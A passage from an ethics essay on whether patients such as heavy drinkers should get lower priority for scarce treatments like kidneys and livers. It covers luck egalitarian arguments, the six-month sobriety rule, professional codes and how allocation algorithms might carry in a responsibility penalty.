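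On the earlier figures, B was 48 percent likely to be responsible, so the hospital should hold the lottery even under the lower standard. Better evidence could change that. Shaw and Levy think the first mistake does extra harm because it stigmatises B, whereas a patient who loses a lottery has not been judged. That is a reason to set the standard above 50 percent, but it doesn't show that evidence could never be good enough.

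The presumption of responsibility that Chan and colleagues suggest would instead put the burden of proof on patients. It would save time, and it might work if nearly all heavy drinkers had enough control and knowledge to be responsible. But if 40 out of 100 heavy drinkers were not responsible and only half of those 40 could prove it, the hospital would wrongly penalise the other 20, who would probably be too ill, too poor or too badly educated to make their case. Shaw notes, about a different proposal, that patients who understand the system can easily invent excuses while the most vulnerable struggle to explain real ones. Presuming responsibility requires evidence that patients usually are responsible, and the evidence about habits and addiction makes that doubtful.

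### What more data could show

An AI system might have far more information about B than any doctor does. It could combine decades of medical records with data from a watch that tracks sleep and exercise, and perhaps with records of what B bought. This information would give it a much better idea of how much B drank, but would be less help in judging whether B met the conditions for responsibility.

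| Condition | What the data might contain | What might still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Drinking patterns, a diagnosis of addiction, attempts to stop | How hard it was for B to stop |
| Knowledge | A doctor's warning, a leaflet, an online search | Whether B understood and believed it |
| Causation | Test results, the relative risk for similar patients | Whether B would have become ill anyway |
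| Circumstances | Income, neighbourhood, family history | Which of these should excuse B |

The same pattern of behaviour can support opposite conclusions. If B stopped drinking for three months and then started again, this may show that B was able to stop, or that B tried hard and failed. Ten years of drinking every evening could reflect a settled preference or an addiction. We wouldn't necessarily be able to tell which from more data about the drinking.

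Data could considerably improve estimates of what caused a patient's illness. In the invented smoking example above, a system that knew a sick smoker had the gene could replace the average of 50 percent with 67 percent. It could also find evidence that excuses patients, such as repeated requests for addiction treatment that wasn't available. A hospital could reasonably use such evidence to reject an accusation, even if it couldn't use the same records to prove one.

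Better prediction creates a problem for Roemer's approach in particular. A system with enough data could sort people into thousands of types and predict B's drinking closely from B's genes, childhood and neighbourhood. The more of B's behaviour these circumstances explain, the less remains to attribute to B. The remainder might reflect free choice or a circumstance that nobody recorded. If programmers treat everything the system can't predict as B's responsibility, B's responsibility will depend partly on how good their data are.

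Data also cannot determine which circumstances ought to count. In *Can health justice be measured?*, Shahrivari (2026) argues that health indicators, including measures of risky behaviour and preventable disease, have no moral meaning until someone interprets them through a theory of justice. He is writing about population statistics, but the same is true of one patient's file. Two systems with identical records of B's drinking could reach different conclusions because their designers disagreed about whether a stressful job is an excuse.

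Hospitals might learn more by giving people a real chance to change. Brown describes the idea of "golden opportunities", in which patients get the knowledge, skills and support they need to change an unhealthy habit. If a hospital explained the danger to B, offered effective treatment for alcohol addiction at a convenient time and made sure B understood, a refusal would be better evidence of responsibility than years of data from a watch. Even then, B might refuse because of depression or fear of losing a job. An AI system could ask B about this, but if the answer affected who got a kidney, B would have a strong reason to give the answer that helped.

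## Whether judging responsibility wrongs the patient

Suppose a hospital could find out exactly how responsible B was for losing both kidneys. The doubts about control, knowledge and causation would disappear, but some critics would still object to putting B second. They think such a rule would be disrespectful or discriminatory, or would require doctors to do something that isn't their job.

### What patients would have to reveal

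In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), Jonathan Wolff imagines someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. A luck egalitarian state owes this person support only if the unemployment is bad luck. To get help, the person has to convince officials that they tried hard and that nobody would hire them. Wolff calls this a "shameful revelation" and thinks a state that demands it fails to respect its citizens.

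B's position is more like that of Wolff's claimant than it seems. The claimant has to admit to a lack of talent and B would have to admit to drinking, but B's best hope under a responsibility discount is a good excuse. B might have to tell the hospital about a violent childhood or years of failed attempts to stop drinking, and then prove it. Anderson objects that people in this position must make an "undignified spectacle" of themselves and have a reason to present themselves as helpless. The hospital would also have to investigate A, since it can't otherwise know that A is blameless.

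In *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (2013), Firth answers Wolff by arguing that people feel shame only if they believe they lack a quality that matters to their worth as a person. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society wouldn't think marketable talents matter in this way, so they wouldn't be ashamed of lacking them.

This helps B less, because Firth limits her argument to natural talents and thinks we can hold people responsible for traits such as laziness. If a society ranked patients by how prudently they had lived, B could easily conclude that drinking had made B a worse person. A luck egalitarian can reply that imprudence needn't be a moral fault, as with the skier who breaks a leg, but I doubt many patients would find this comforting.

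How much the shame matters depends on what is at stake. If A will otherwise die, the harm of an embarrassing interview for B seems minor by comparison. It seems more serious if the hospital is only deciding who waits longer for a hip operation, especially since it would have to question everyone in the queue. Firth reports that Wolff later looked for gentler methods, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling.

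### Contempt and pity

Anderson's phrase "contemptuous pity" applies to the people luck egalitarians help, not the people they turn away. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends compensation cheques to disabled and untalented people, with letters explaining that their lives are less worth living or that their talents are meagre. In the transplant case, A would get the letter. But telling A "your kidneys failed through no fault of your own" doesn't imply that A is inferior, so the charge of contemptuous pity is weak here.

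Anderson complains, on behalf of people like B, that the state has no business judging how they used their freedom. Her example is a man with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. Officials would have to decide whether he should have resisted more firmly, given pressure from other soldiers, the stress of combat and the chances he had to quit after the war. Anderson calls such judgments "grossly intrusive" and moralising. Roemer's scheme would hold steelworkers to a lower standard than professors, and she criticises him for ignoring what that would express about the steelworkers.

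But courts routinely make judgments like these when they decide how far provocation or hardship excuses a crime. So judging how someone used their freedom can't always be disrespectful, and Anderson needs to explain why it is worse in a hospital. Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* replies that Anderson's charges of pity, intrusion and stigma misdescribe the theory.

### The defence from double effect

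*Why a responsibility sensitive healthcare system is not disrespectful* (Tsiakiri, 2025) argues that respect for patients can support taking responsibility into account. Tsiakiri defends only higher charges and longer waits for treatment that isn't life-saving, and only once everyone's basic health needs are met. Her conclusion therefore doesn't cover A and B, though her arguments might apply to them.

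In Tsiakiri's example, two patients need the only available cornea. One has always looked after their eyes but caught a bacterial infection. The other builds models with power tools, never wears safety glasses and overuses contact lenses. Tsiakiri would put the careful patient first. She appeals to the *doctrine of double effect*, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm they foresee but don't intend. Its main conditions are that the good outweighs the harm, the agent keeps the harm as small as possible, the act is acceptable in itself, and the harm isn't a means to the good.

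She argues that the doctors intend only to help the careful patient and merely foresee the other's loss. One patient gains and one loses whatever the doctors do, but she adds that the policy will also encourage other people to look after their health, so the good outweighs the harm. She concedes that the doctors don't minimise the harm but thinks it is enough that they meet the other conditions.

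In *Responsibility and disrespect*, Ehlert and Björk (2026) reply that the harm is intended. An incentive works only if imprudent patients lose something, so the hospital would be making an example of them to influence everyone else. Ehlert and Björk also doubt that luck egalitarians would spare the imprudent patient even if they could.

That doubt seems unfair to most luck egalitarians, who would happily treat both patients if there were two corneas. The careful patient would see just as well if the other got a cornea elsewhere, so the other's loss isn't a means to the cure. But Ehlert and Björk are right about incentives, and this leaves Tsiakiri with two conditions she can't meet together. If she counts the incentive as part of the good, the careless patient's loss becomes a means to it. If she leaves it out, she must show that helping the careful patient is better than helping the careless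 one, which is what the luck egalitarian argument was supposed to establish. Higher charges are harder to defend than longer waits, because a hospital can raise money from patients only by making them pay.

We also can't use the doctrine to judge whether the hospital's reason for choosing was respectful. A hospital that always gave corneas to white patients could say that it intended only to help them and merely foresaw that Black patients would go blind. So double effect might show that putting B second isn't using B, but it can't show that B's drinking is a good reason for doing so.

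### A duty to stay healthy

Tsiakiri's other argument starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means. It has five steps:

1. We have a binding duty to ourselves and others to preserve our health.
2. People can breach this duty by living unhealthily.
3. When they do, they treat themselves or others as mere means, which is disrespectful.
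4. So respect gives us a reason to prevent or reduce such breaches.
5. A responsibility-sensitive health system could do this by giving people an incentive.

In support of step 1, she compares heavy smoking or drinking to a slow suicide, which Kant would condemn. She also argues that people who wreck their health take more than their fair share of medical care. One cigarette or fatty meal doesn't breach the duty, because only a habit that is likely to cause serious damage, and eventually does, can breach it.

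Ehlert and Björk point out that hospitals try to save people who attempt suicide, so comparing smokers to them hardly supports giving smokers less care. Most people who overeat also want to go on living. Ehlert and Björk then imagine two very healthy people who need a kidney, one of whom occasionally had some wine or chocolate. If partial responsibility is enough to count against a patient, this person could be denied the kidney because of a few treats. If it isn't, Tsiakiri has to say how much is too much. Her restriction to seriously harmful habits partly answers this, but it doesn't set a level.

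Ehlert and Björk also deny that the health system should enforce the duty, even if it exists. They think neglecting one's health is more like lying than theft, because it's hard to identify anyone whose rights it violates. States punish theft because it violates somebody's rights, but they leave most lies alone. This argument isn't fully convincing, since tax evasion rarely has an identifiable victim either and states rightly punish it. But they don't punish it through the health system. A tax evader who needs a kidney has failed to pay a fair share more clearly than B has, and hardly anyone would put the tax evader second.

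Step 5 is therefore the weakest. Step 1 is doubtful as a duty to oneself but somewhat plausible as a duty to others, at least for habits that place large burdens on them. Steps 2 to 4 are then plausible for those habits. But step 4 supports treatment for addiction at least as well as it supports a penalty, and Tsiakiri hasn't shown that a lower place in the queue is the right response to a breach of duty.

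A luck egalitarian could avoid the appeal to duty and use responsibility only to break ties. Ehlert and Björk find it paradoxical that a reason too weak to outweigh anything else should decide who gets treated. A weak reason can properly decide a close case, but then it should also outweigh a trivial medical difference, which a strict tie-breaker never does.

### Whether drinkers are a group

Opponents of plans to give personal responsibility a bigger role in Britain's National Health Service called the plans discriminatory. In *Discrimination Based on Personal Responsibility*, Albertsen (2023) asks whether this is true of a policy that makes people wait longer, or pay part of the cost of their treatment, if they are responsible for their bad health. He assumes that the policy covers every kind of risky behaviour, that hospitals can easily tell who is responsible, and that everyone had roughly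 equal opportunities.

On one influential theory, discrimination is wrong because it harms members of a *socially salient group*, which is a group that people notice and respond to in many areas of life, such as a race or a sex. Albertsen agrees that the policy harms people, but he doubts that those responsible for their bad health form such a group. They include hikers and road cyclists as well as smokers, and the same person may be responsible for bad teeth but not for injuries from a car crash. Smokers might be a salient group, but the policy doesn't disadvantage those who stay healthy.

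This is a good defence of a policy that covers everything, but a poor one for a rule that singles out drinking. When people regard someone as an alcoholic, they often treat that person differently as an employee, a parent or a friend, so heavy drinkers may well be a salient group. If a hospital also treated a diagnosis of alcohol addiction as evidence of responsibility, B would lose priority largely because of the label.

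Other theories hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, and most of them don't require a salient group. Albertsen accepts that the policy is discrimination in the neutral sense that it treats some people worse because of a trait. He considers three ways it might be disrespectful:

- **The attitudes behind it.** Legislators might despise the people it affects. Albertsen replies that we can want people to bear some of the cost of their choices without thinking badly of them.
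- **What it expresses.** On Deborah Hellman's account, a policy can demean people, whatever anyone feels about them, if a powerful institution uses it to mark them as having lower status. Albertsen replies that somebody has to wait whenever treatment is scarce, and that a broad policy doesn't mark anyone as inferior.
- **How it treats their interests and choices.** The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks we must give people's interests equal weight "absent good reasons for discounting them", and must take their choices seriously. Albertsen thinks a responsible choice is a plausible reason, and that ignoring people's choices would respect their autonomy less.

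The third reply shows that the charge of discrimination settles little by itself. The two sides disagree about whether B's drinking is a good reason to discount B's interests, so Eidelson's account leads back to the luck egalitarian argument.

### When a habit stands in for poverty

Albertsen warns that such a policy, if implemented badly in a country with large social inequalities, would probably lead to harmful and disrespectful discrimination. This prediction depends heavily on his assumptions, as an invented example shows. A hospital has 1,000 poorer and 1,000 richer patients. Smoking has made 300 of the poorer patients and 100 of the richer ones ill, and half of those poorer smokers and 80 percent of those richer ones are responsible for their illness. Another 20 poorer and 120 richer patients are responsible for injuries from risky sports.

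| Who gets lower priority | Poorer patients | Richer patients | Share who are poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ill from smoking | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Only the smokers who are responsible | 150 | 80 | 65% |
| Everyone responsible, including for sports injuries | 170 | 200 | 46% |

Measuring responsibility perfectly helps a little, and covering other risks helps more. But the last row looks fair only because the richer patients in this example take so many other risks. Albertsen accepts that even a perfectly accurate policy might mainly burden poorer people. He correctly adds that many luck egalitarians would oppose the social inequalities behind this, but their opposition doesn't shorten patients' waits.

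A neutral rule that burdens one group more than others may amount to *indirect* discrimination, which Albertsen leaves for later work. If doctors ask patients from one ethnic minority about alcohol more often than they ask others, a rule about recorded drinking would move members of that minority down the list without mentioning ethnicity. British equality law covers indirect discrimination by race, so a hospital would have to justify the rule. The law gives people no similar protection for being poor.

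### Whether clinicians should judge at all

The remaining objection is that doctors should treat people according to need and leave judgments about conduct to others. The hospital does this when it treats Bob, the reckless driver, just as it treats Ann. Anderson gives the example of the Red Cross, which helps all victims of a war, including the aggressors.

The American Medical Association (AMA) applies a similar principle to policies as well as to individual doctors. Its *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), an opinion in its code of ethics, covers organs, intensive-care beds and ventilators. It calls for doctors to support policies based on medical need, including urgency and likely benefit, and rules out "patient contribution to illness" as a basis. If patients don't differ substantially, the choice should depend on an objective and transparent mechanism. The hospital would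 therefore choose between A and B by something like a lottery, and couldn't use B's drinking even to break the tie.

The General Medical Council (GMC) sets the standards for doctors in Britain. Its *Good medical practice* (2023), in effect since January 2024, says doctors must not refuse or delay treatment because they believe that "a patient's actions or choices contributed to their condition". When doctors decide which patients get priority, they must do so by clinical need. The GMC's *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* (2026) repeats the ban on refusing or delaying treatment.

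The ban covers more than moralising. The MDU, a doctors' defence organisation, quotes other GMC guidance in *Conscientious objection* that tells doctors not to refuse to treat the results of lifestyle choices they object to. The newer wording also forbids a luck egalitarian doctor from putting B second, even if the doctor doesn't object to drinking at all.

A 1996 amendment to Sweden's health care law bars officials and doctors from setting priorities by whether patients caused their own illness, according to *Are smokers less deserving of expensive treatment?* (Björk, Lynøe and Juth, 2015). In 2007 a report from the country's National Centre for Priority Setting proposed adding a responsibility principle, but the proposal met strong opposition. The rule was unchanged in 2015, and Albertsen still described it as Swedish policy in 2023. However, the trial in the 2015 paper suggests that some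 Swedish doctors favour non-smokers anyway.

Norway has no explicit ban. Its law sets priorities by the severity of the condition, the expected benefit and cost-effectiveness (Traina and Feiring, 2020, *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly*). But some Norwegian policy documents suggest that doctors could give weight to lifestyle in particular situations.

These rules show what professions and governments have decided, but we still need to ask whether they are right. Even if judging patients isn't a doctor's job, it might be someone else's. A parliament could set the discount, and a separate office could assess patients. But that office would need to know how much B drank, and much of its evidence would come from what B told doctors. Patients who knew this might hide their drinking and get worse care. This risk seems a better argument for the codes than the division of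 labour, because it applies whoever decides.

### Charging for conduct without an inquiry

In Germany, Albertsen reports, patients pay more of their own dental bills if they haven't gone to check-ups often enough. The insurer needs only a record of appointments, so patients don't have to explain how many sweets they ate, and the dentist can treat everyone alike. The scheme largely avoids the objections about shameful revelations and the doctor's role. The objection that it discriminates still applies if poorer people find it harder to get to appointments.

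The Dutch have used personal responsibility as one criterion for deciding what public health care covers. A rule like this excludes treatments rather than individual patients, so nobody has to confess anything, but it can't distinguish a careless patient from an unlucky one. Local NHS bodies in England have come closer to judging individuals by proposing to restrict non-urgent surgery for smokers and obese people. Such restrictions may have a medical rationale, as do abstinence rules for liver transplants, so they don't necessarily give patients' interests less weight because of their past choices.

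### Which charges apply to a machine

An algorithm that ranks patients presumably feels no contempt for B, but the complaint about attitudes still applies to the people who decided that it should penalise drinking and ignore rugby. The complaint about what a policy expresses also remains, since on Hellman's account that depends on the institution's power and the policy's context. This second complaint may even be stronger when software does the ranking, because a doctor who puts B second makes one decision, perhaps hastily, while a hospital that builds the discount into its software adopts a standing rule for everyone.

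Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help. Anderson argues that self-respecting citizens would reject principles that treat them as inferiors even if the state kept those principles secret. The AMA also wants patients to get an explanation when an allocation policy denies them treatment, so someone would have to tell B that the drinking had counted in the decision.

The algorithm would need the same private information as a human judge. Some patients might find it easier to type their answers than to face a doctor. Firth thinks embarrassment depends a good deal on who is listening but shame doesn't, because shame comes from what people believe about themselves. A hospital could spare patients the interview by taking data from their watches and shopping records. But this would be more intrusive, and B would lose the chance to explain. To compare patients fairly, the hospital would have to collect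 these data about all of them.

Albertsen's defence requires a rule to be applied consistently and to cover every kind of risky behaviour. Software could apply a rule more consistently than doctors do, but the data may make full coverage impossible. Medical records often mention smoking and alcohol but seldom mention rock climbing, so an algorithm that relied on them would apply its rule to smokers and drinkers but miss most climbers. Ehlert and Björk also worry that complicated rules slow doctors down, and that under pressure doctors will assume a patient was imprudent without checking. A computer can apply a complicated rule quickly, but somebody still has to check the facts.

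The professional codes differ in how clearly they apply to machines. The AMA's opinion clearly covers an allocation algorithm, because the algorithm is a policy. The GMC's ban concerns what a doctor *believes* about a patient's choices, and a doctor who follows a computer's ranking may not know that B's drinking affected it. That doctor might not technically break the ban, but B would wait just as long. The GMC's separate rule about clinical need gives B some protection, but only if the doctor can depart from the ranking.

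## Reasons that look forward: prognosis, relapse and incentives

A hospital that ranks patients by how many years a transplant would add may put B second purely because B might drink again and lose the new organ.

Suppose A would gain ten years from the kidney. B has a 70 percent chance of staying sober and also gaining ten, and a 30 percent chance of drinking heavily again and gaining only five. B's expected gain is 8.5 years, so a hospital that ranks patients by expected gain would put A first. A luck egalitarian hospital would do the same, and nobody could tell from the list which reason either hospital had used.

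### The equal-prognosis test

The original case and the experiments based on it separate the two reasons by giving A and B the same prognosis. A hospital that still prefers A must have a reason other than prognosis.

Now suppose that another patient, D, never drank but has an immune system so likely to attack the kidney that D's expected gain is 8.5 years, the same as the original B's. A hospital that considers only prognosis would give D and B equal priority. If the hospital ranks D ahead of B, it is counting B's drinking against B apart from any effect on prognosis.

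Many hospitals may have both reasons, and the test can then show how much each contributes. If a hospital scores B's 8.5 years as 6, prognosis explains the drop from 10 to 8.5, but the further cut of about 30 percent needs another explanation. The hospital might blame B, but it might instead want to discourage other people from drinking, or fear that the public will stop donating organs if drinkers get them. Those last two reasons also look forward, but they concern other people's behaviour rather than B's health.

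### The six-month rule

The most important real case is the six-month rule for liver transplants, which required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for at least six months before joining a waiting list. *Why the 6-Month Sobriety Rule for Liver Transplantation Is Being Abandoned*, an article from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, traces the rule to a 1984 paper. Early hospital protocols required anywhere from two months to two years of sobriety. By 1997, 85 percent of American programmes required six months.

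In *Clinical outcomes of early versus standard liver transplantation*, Symeou, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three traditional arguments for the rule, none of which involves fault. Some livers recover once the patient stops drinking. Sobriety before a transplant probably predicts sobriety afterwards. Scarce livers should go to the patients least likely to damage them by drinking.

The strongest argument for making patients wait for a transplant is that their livers may recover if they stop drinking. Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues (2026), in *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026*, describe a study of 633 patients whose scarred livers had begun to fail. About 31 percent stopped drinking and recovered enough to be free of the main complications, though only 12 percent did so within a year. This reason passes the equal-prognosis test because doctors would also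 wait before operating on a blameless patient whose liver might recover.

But it applies only to patients who can survive the wait. Severe alcohol-related hepatitis is a sudden inflammation of the liver, usually after a long period of heavy drinking. Symeou and colleagues put six-month survival at under 25 percent for patients who don't respond to steroids. Making these patients wait six months is close to refusing them a transplant.

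The argument from relapse is weaker than it looks. In one study that AASLD cites, the length of a patient's sobriety predicted relapse with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 40 percent. Suppose 22 of every 100 recipients would drink again, the average in a large meta-analysis that Ferrarese and colleagues cite. A cut-off with that accuracy would flag about 18 of those 22, but also about 47 of the other 78. Nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would have stayed sober.

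The length of sobriety helps somewhat in predicting relapse. In *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post-Transplant Alcohol Relapse*, each extra month of abstinence was associated with 4 percent lower odds of relapse. At that rate, six more months would reduce a 22 percent risk to about 18 percent. This gives doctors a reason to consider how long a patient has been sober, but not to treat the sixth month as a threshold. However, *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* reports that several multicentre studies found no clear association between length of sobriety and relapse.

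### What happened when doctors stopped waiting

In 2011 a French-led group published results for 26 patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis who had received livers without the usual wait. Six months later 77 percent were alive, compared with 23 percent of patients who had no transplant and were matched for age, sex and severity of illness. AASLD notes that only about 2 percent of patients with the disease met the entry conditions, which included a supportive family and no severe psychiatric disorder. The doctors hadn't assigned patients at random, but family support could hardly explain a gap of 54 percentage points.

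That study compared early transplants with no transplant. Symeou and colleagues pooled 12 studies, covering 2,323 patients, that compared early transplants with transplants after the usual wait. A figure above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common after an early transplant.

| Outcome | Relative risk after early transplant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.94 | 0.73–1.22 |
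| Loss of the new liver | 0.97 | 0.74–1.27 |
| Any return to drinking | 1.37 | 0.95–2.00 |
| Any return to drinking, alcohol-related hepatitis only | 1.56 | 1.08–2.26 |

Early recipients survived about as well as those who waited six months, although they were generally sicker at the time of surgery. They probably drank somewhat more often. None of the 12 studies had a low risk of bias. The comparison also leaves out the rule's main harm, because patients who died during the six-month wait never received a transplant.

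The one prospective trial that compared drinking in the two groups supports the same conclusion. Mega, Franchi and colleagues (2026), in *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation*, report that 34 percent of early recipients drank again, compared with 25 percent of the others. As Ferrarese and colleagues point out, the trial could not show that early recipients were no more likely to drink again.

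How much this matters depends on how people drink. An American study of 146 early recipients found four patterns. The patient numbers below come from AASLD and the survival rates from Ferrarese and colleagues.

| Drinking after the transplant | Patients | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 95% |
| Light, starting after the first year | 9 | 100% |
| Light, starting in the first year | 22 | 62% |
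| Heavy, starting in the first year | 12 | 53% |

The average five-year survival rate across all four groups is about 87 percent. If drinking explains the whole difference between that and 95 percent, it lowered these patients' survival rate by 8 percentage points on average. A hospital that knew only that someone belonged to this group could therefore justify a weight of about 0.91 based on prognosis. A less carefully selected group would probably do worse, but these figures don't support exclusion.

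### How much of the rule was blame

AASLD provides what is in effect the second half of the equal-prognosis test, a comparison with other liver diseases. Before modern antiviral drugs, hepatitis C and autoimmune hepatitis both came back after transplants more often than alcohol-related disease did. Transplant programmes accepted those results, yet they applied the six-month rule to patients with alcohol-related disease, whose outcomes were comparable or better. The chance of recovering without a transplant explains part of the difference, since waiting wouldn't have cured hepatitis C, but it can't explain making people wait when they were almost certain to die before the six months were over.

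Some doctors were fairly open about their other reasons. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* lists, as one of the usual reasons for the rule, a fear that giving livers to people with a "self-inflicted disease" would seem unfair. AASLD adds that some people worried about losing donors. A hospital acting on that worry would have a forward-looking reason, but only because the public blames drinkers.

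Blame can also distort the prognosis. Mega and colleagues argue that teams that reject moralising may still bring it back as a prediction, such as "they will drink the graft away". A doctor's disapproval of Solomon, the heavy drinker who refused help, could lead the doctor to overestimate his risk of relapse. Solomon would then lose priority because of blame, even though the doctor sincerely cites only his prospects.

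The part blame played in the rule can't be measured exactly. A wait makes medical sense for stable patients whose livers might recover, and the rule is a real but weak predictor of relapse. But prognosis doesn't justify a fixed wait for patients who couldn't survive six months, so blame or fear of public opinion was probably a large part of the reason for applying the rule to them.

### Where policy stands in 2026

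Recent accounts disagree about how widely the six-month rule still applies. Symeou and colleagues say that most centres worldwide still require six months of abstinence, though two of the three papers they cite in support were published in 1998 and 2015. Mega and colleagues say that American practice has moved decisively away from mandatory abstinence and that European centres no longer require a fixed period. Germany is at least a partial exception. Ferrarese and colleagues report that German guidance generally requires six months of abstinence before patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis can join the list, but lets experts approve exceptions for acute cases.

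In Britain, the selection policy in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026) has been in force since March and lists a special form for early transplants in severe alcohol-related hepatitis. The United States has never had a national six-month rule. According to Salon (2019), the organisation that manages the waiting list considered one about twenty-five years ago but took no final action, so transplant centres and insurers set their own. Alcohol-related hepatitis accounted for under 1 percent of American liver transplants before 2011 and about 15 percent by 2020.

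### Predicting what patients will do

Hospitals that drop the fixed wait still have to decide how to treat predictions about patients' behaviour. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) imagine two patients who need the same liver. Both are twice as likely as average to reject it in the first year, one because of their immune system and the other because they probably won't take their anti-rejection drugs. They argue that the hospital should treat the two patients alike, because it can expect the same benefit from either transplant.

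Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues base their case for counting behaviour on the extra years of life that better predictions would produce from the same number of livers, not on blame. A patient who dies for lack of a liver never gets the chance to take or skip the drugs needed after a transplant, so the hospital would be penalising something that never happened. One could reply that the patient was responsible for earlier choices that made skipping them more likely. They consider this reply but still find it hard to justify such a severe penalty in advance.

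One objection is that behaviour is harder to predict than biology. One reply compares predictions of each using a measure called the AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who will relapse than to one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. An early AI model of harmful drinking after a liver transplant scored 0.692. MELD, the score that many countries use to rank liver patients by urgency, scores about 0.7. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts MELD but rejects behavioural predictions as too inaccurate, although both would rank about three in ten pairs of patients wrongly.

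They give less attention to how hospitals can change the behaviour they are predicting. *Treatment of alcohol use disorder in alcohol-associated liver disease* pooled eight observational studies of transplant recipients and found 59 percent less relapse among those treated for their drinking. An effect that large would reduce a 22 percent risk to about 10 percent. The true effect may be smaller, since people who accept treatment may already be more determined to stop. Still, a hospital that offers no treatment and then marks B down for a high risk of relapse is partly responsible for B's poor prognosis.

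Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 adults in Britain. Everyone read that a 90 percent accurate AI system had used a genetic test to predict that Patient X was twice as likely as Patient Y to lose a new liver within six months. One randomly chosen group read that the reason was X's immune system, and the other read that X was less likely to take the drugs. In the immune system group, 91.9 percent agreed that Y should have priority, compared with 69.8 percent in the medication group.

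A responsibility discount should have made these people more willing to put X second when X's own behaviour would be the cause, but they were less willing. Perhaps they doubted that anyone can predict behaviour that accurately, or thought X deserved the chance to prove the system wrong. But most participants also wanted to give priority to people who had drunk less in the past. We can't tell from the survey whether they saw past drinking as a fault or as a sign of what would happen next.

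### How a discount can enter through the data

A hospital that forbids penalties for past conduct could still impose one through its software. Since 2018 Britain has allocated livers with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much longer the patient would live with a transplant. One of those facts is whether the patient has hepatitis C. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that this may partly stand in for injecting drugs or drinking, so the score may reflect expected behaviour even though nobody enters it into the formula.

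That is still prognosis if the estimate is right for the individual patient, but crude data can make it wrong. Suppose that of 100 former heavy drinkers, 80 would stay sober and gain ten years, and 20 would relapse and gain five. The average is nine. A model that uses only "history of heavy drinking" gives all of them nine, including B, who has been sober for fifteen years and would gain ten. B ranks behind A despite having the same prognosis. Nobody meant to blame B, but a responsibility discount of 0.9 would have had the same effect on B's ranking.

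The outcome that programmers train the model to predict also matters. A model that predicts *any* drinking would give worse scores to the nine Americans who drank lightly after the first year, even though their five-year survival was 100 percent. A model trained on transplant committees' past decisions will reproduce whatever blame the committees applied. The relapse model in *Multifactor Risk Stratification* uses education level as one of its three inputs, so a hospital that used it to rank patients would let their schooling affect who got a liver.

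Hospitals can check for this by comparing drinkers and non-drinkers with the same score. If the drinkers consistently live longer than the model predicted and the others don't, the model is penalising drinkers by more than their prognosis supports. But the check works only for people who received a transplant. If the model ranks some drinkers too low to get one, the hospital won't find out how well they would have done.

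### Whether a penalty would change behaviour

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, can disagree about B even when A and B have equal prognoses. An *act* consequentialist looks at the results of each decision. Neither choice can undo B's past drinking, so B's fault has no weight in itself. A *rule* consequentialist asks which rule would have the best results if people generally accepted it. If a well-known rule that gave drinkers lower priority led enough people to drink less, it could be right to follow that rule and give A the kidney.

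Such a rule seems to do little harm when it only breaks ties, because one of the two patients will die anyway. It does more harm when it overrides a larger benefit. Suppose that each year it gives 30 kidneys to patients who gain ten years of life, when drinkers would have gained twelve, so 60 years of life are lost. If preventing one case of kidney failure saves 20 years, the rule has to prevent three cases a year to make up for this loss.

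Three is a small number in a large country, so the incentive argument isn't absurd. But an effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect, and an equally small harm would cancel it. Mega and colleagues report that shame already makes people with alcohol-related liver disease less likely to seek help or admit to drinking. If the rule led a few more of them to avoid their doctors, it could cause as many deaths as it prevented.

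The studies of early transplants can't show whether the threat of losing treatment deters anyone, because they follow people who are already ill. National trends don't show this either. Mega and colleagues report that the American death rate from alcohol-related liver disease rose from 6.71 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 12.53 in 2022. The six-month rule was common for much of that time and didn't prevent the rise, but we don't know what would have happened without it.

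The deterrent effect is probably weak. Someone who isn't put off by the risk of liver failure is unlikely to be put off by a lower place in a queue they may never join. Only 10 to 20 percent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, usually after many years. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets already risk death, so the threat of lower priority for hospital care would add little deterrence. Without direct evidence of deterrence, the incentive argument is too speculative to justify letting anyone die.

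The incentive argument is more plausible for patients already being considered for a transplant. A doctor can tell them that they must stop drinking to stay on the list, which gives them an immediate reason to stop. That supports conditions on current drinking, especially if the hospital also offers treatment, but it doesn't support giving B less weight for drinking that ended years ago.

With software, act and rule consequentialists have less to disagree about. A programmer who sets a weight for past drinking adopts a rule for every patient in a single act, so even an act consequentialist has to count the rule's effects on everyone. But a rule can deter only people who know about it. If a model penalises drinkers through their hepatitis C status, and neither patients nor doctors realise this, the penalty can't lead anyone to drink less.

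## When the choice put other people at risk

B's drinking damaged B's own body. Suppose instead that Bob, the reckless driver from the first section, hits an oncoming car, and he and its driver both need the hospital's only free ventilator. The other driver needs it because Bob decided to overtake, and will die if Bob gets it.

Philosophers would say that Bob is *liable* to this harm, meaning that he has lost his right not to suffer it, so the hospital doesn't wrong him by treating the other driver first. This doesn't imply that Bob deserves to die, and it doesn't depend on whether he lived prudently. But if the other patient needed the ventilator because of pneumonia, which Bob did nothing to cause, liability would give the hospital no reason to put Bob second.

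### Runners in front of a truck

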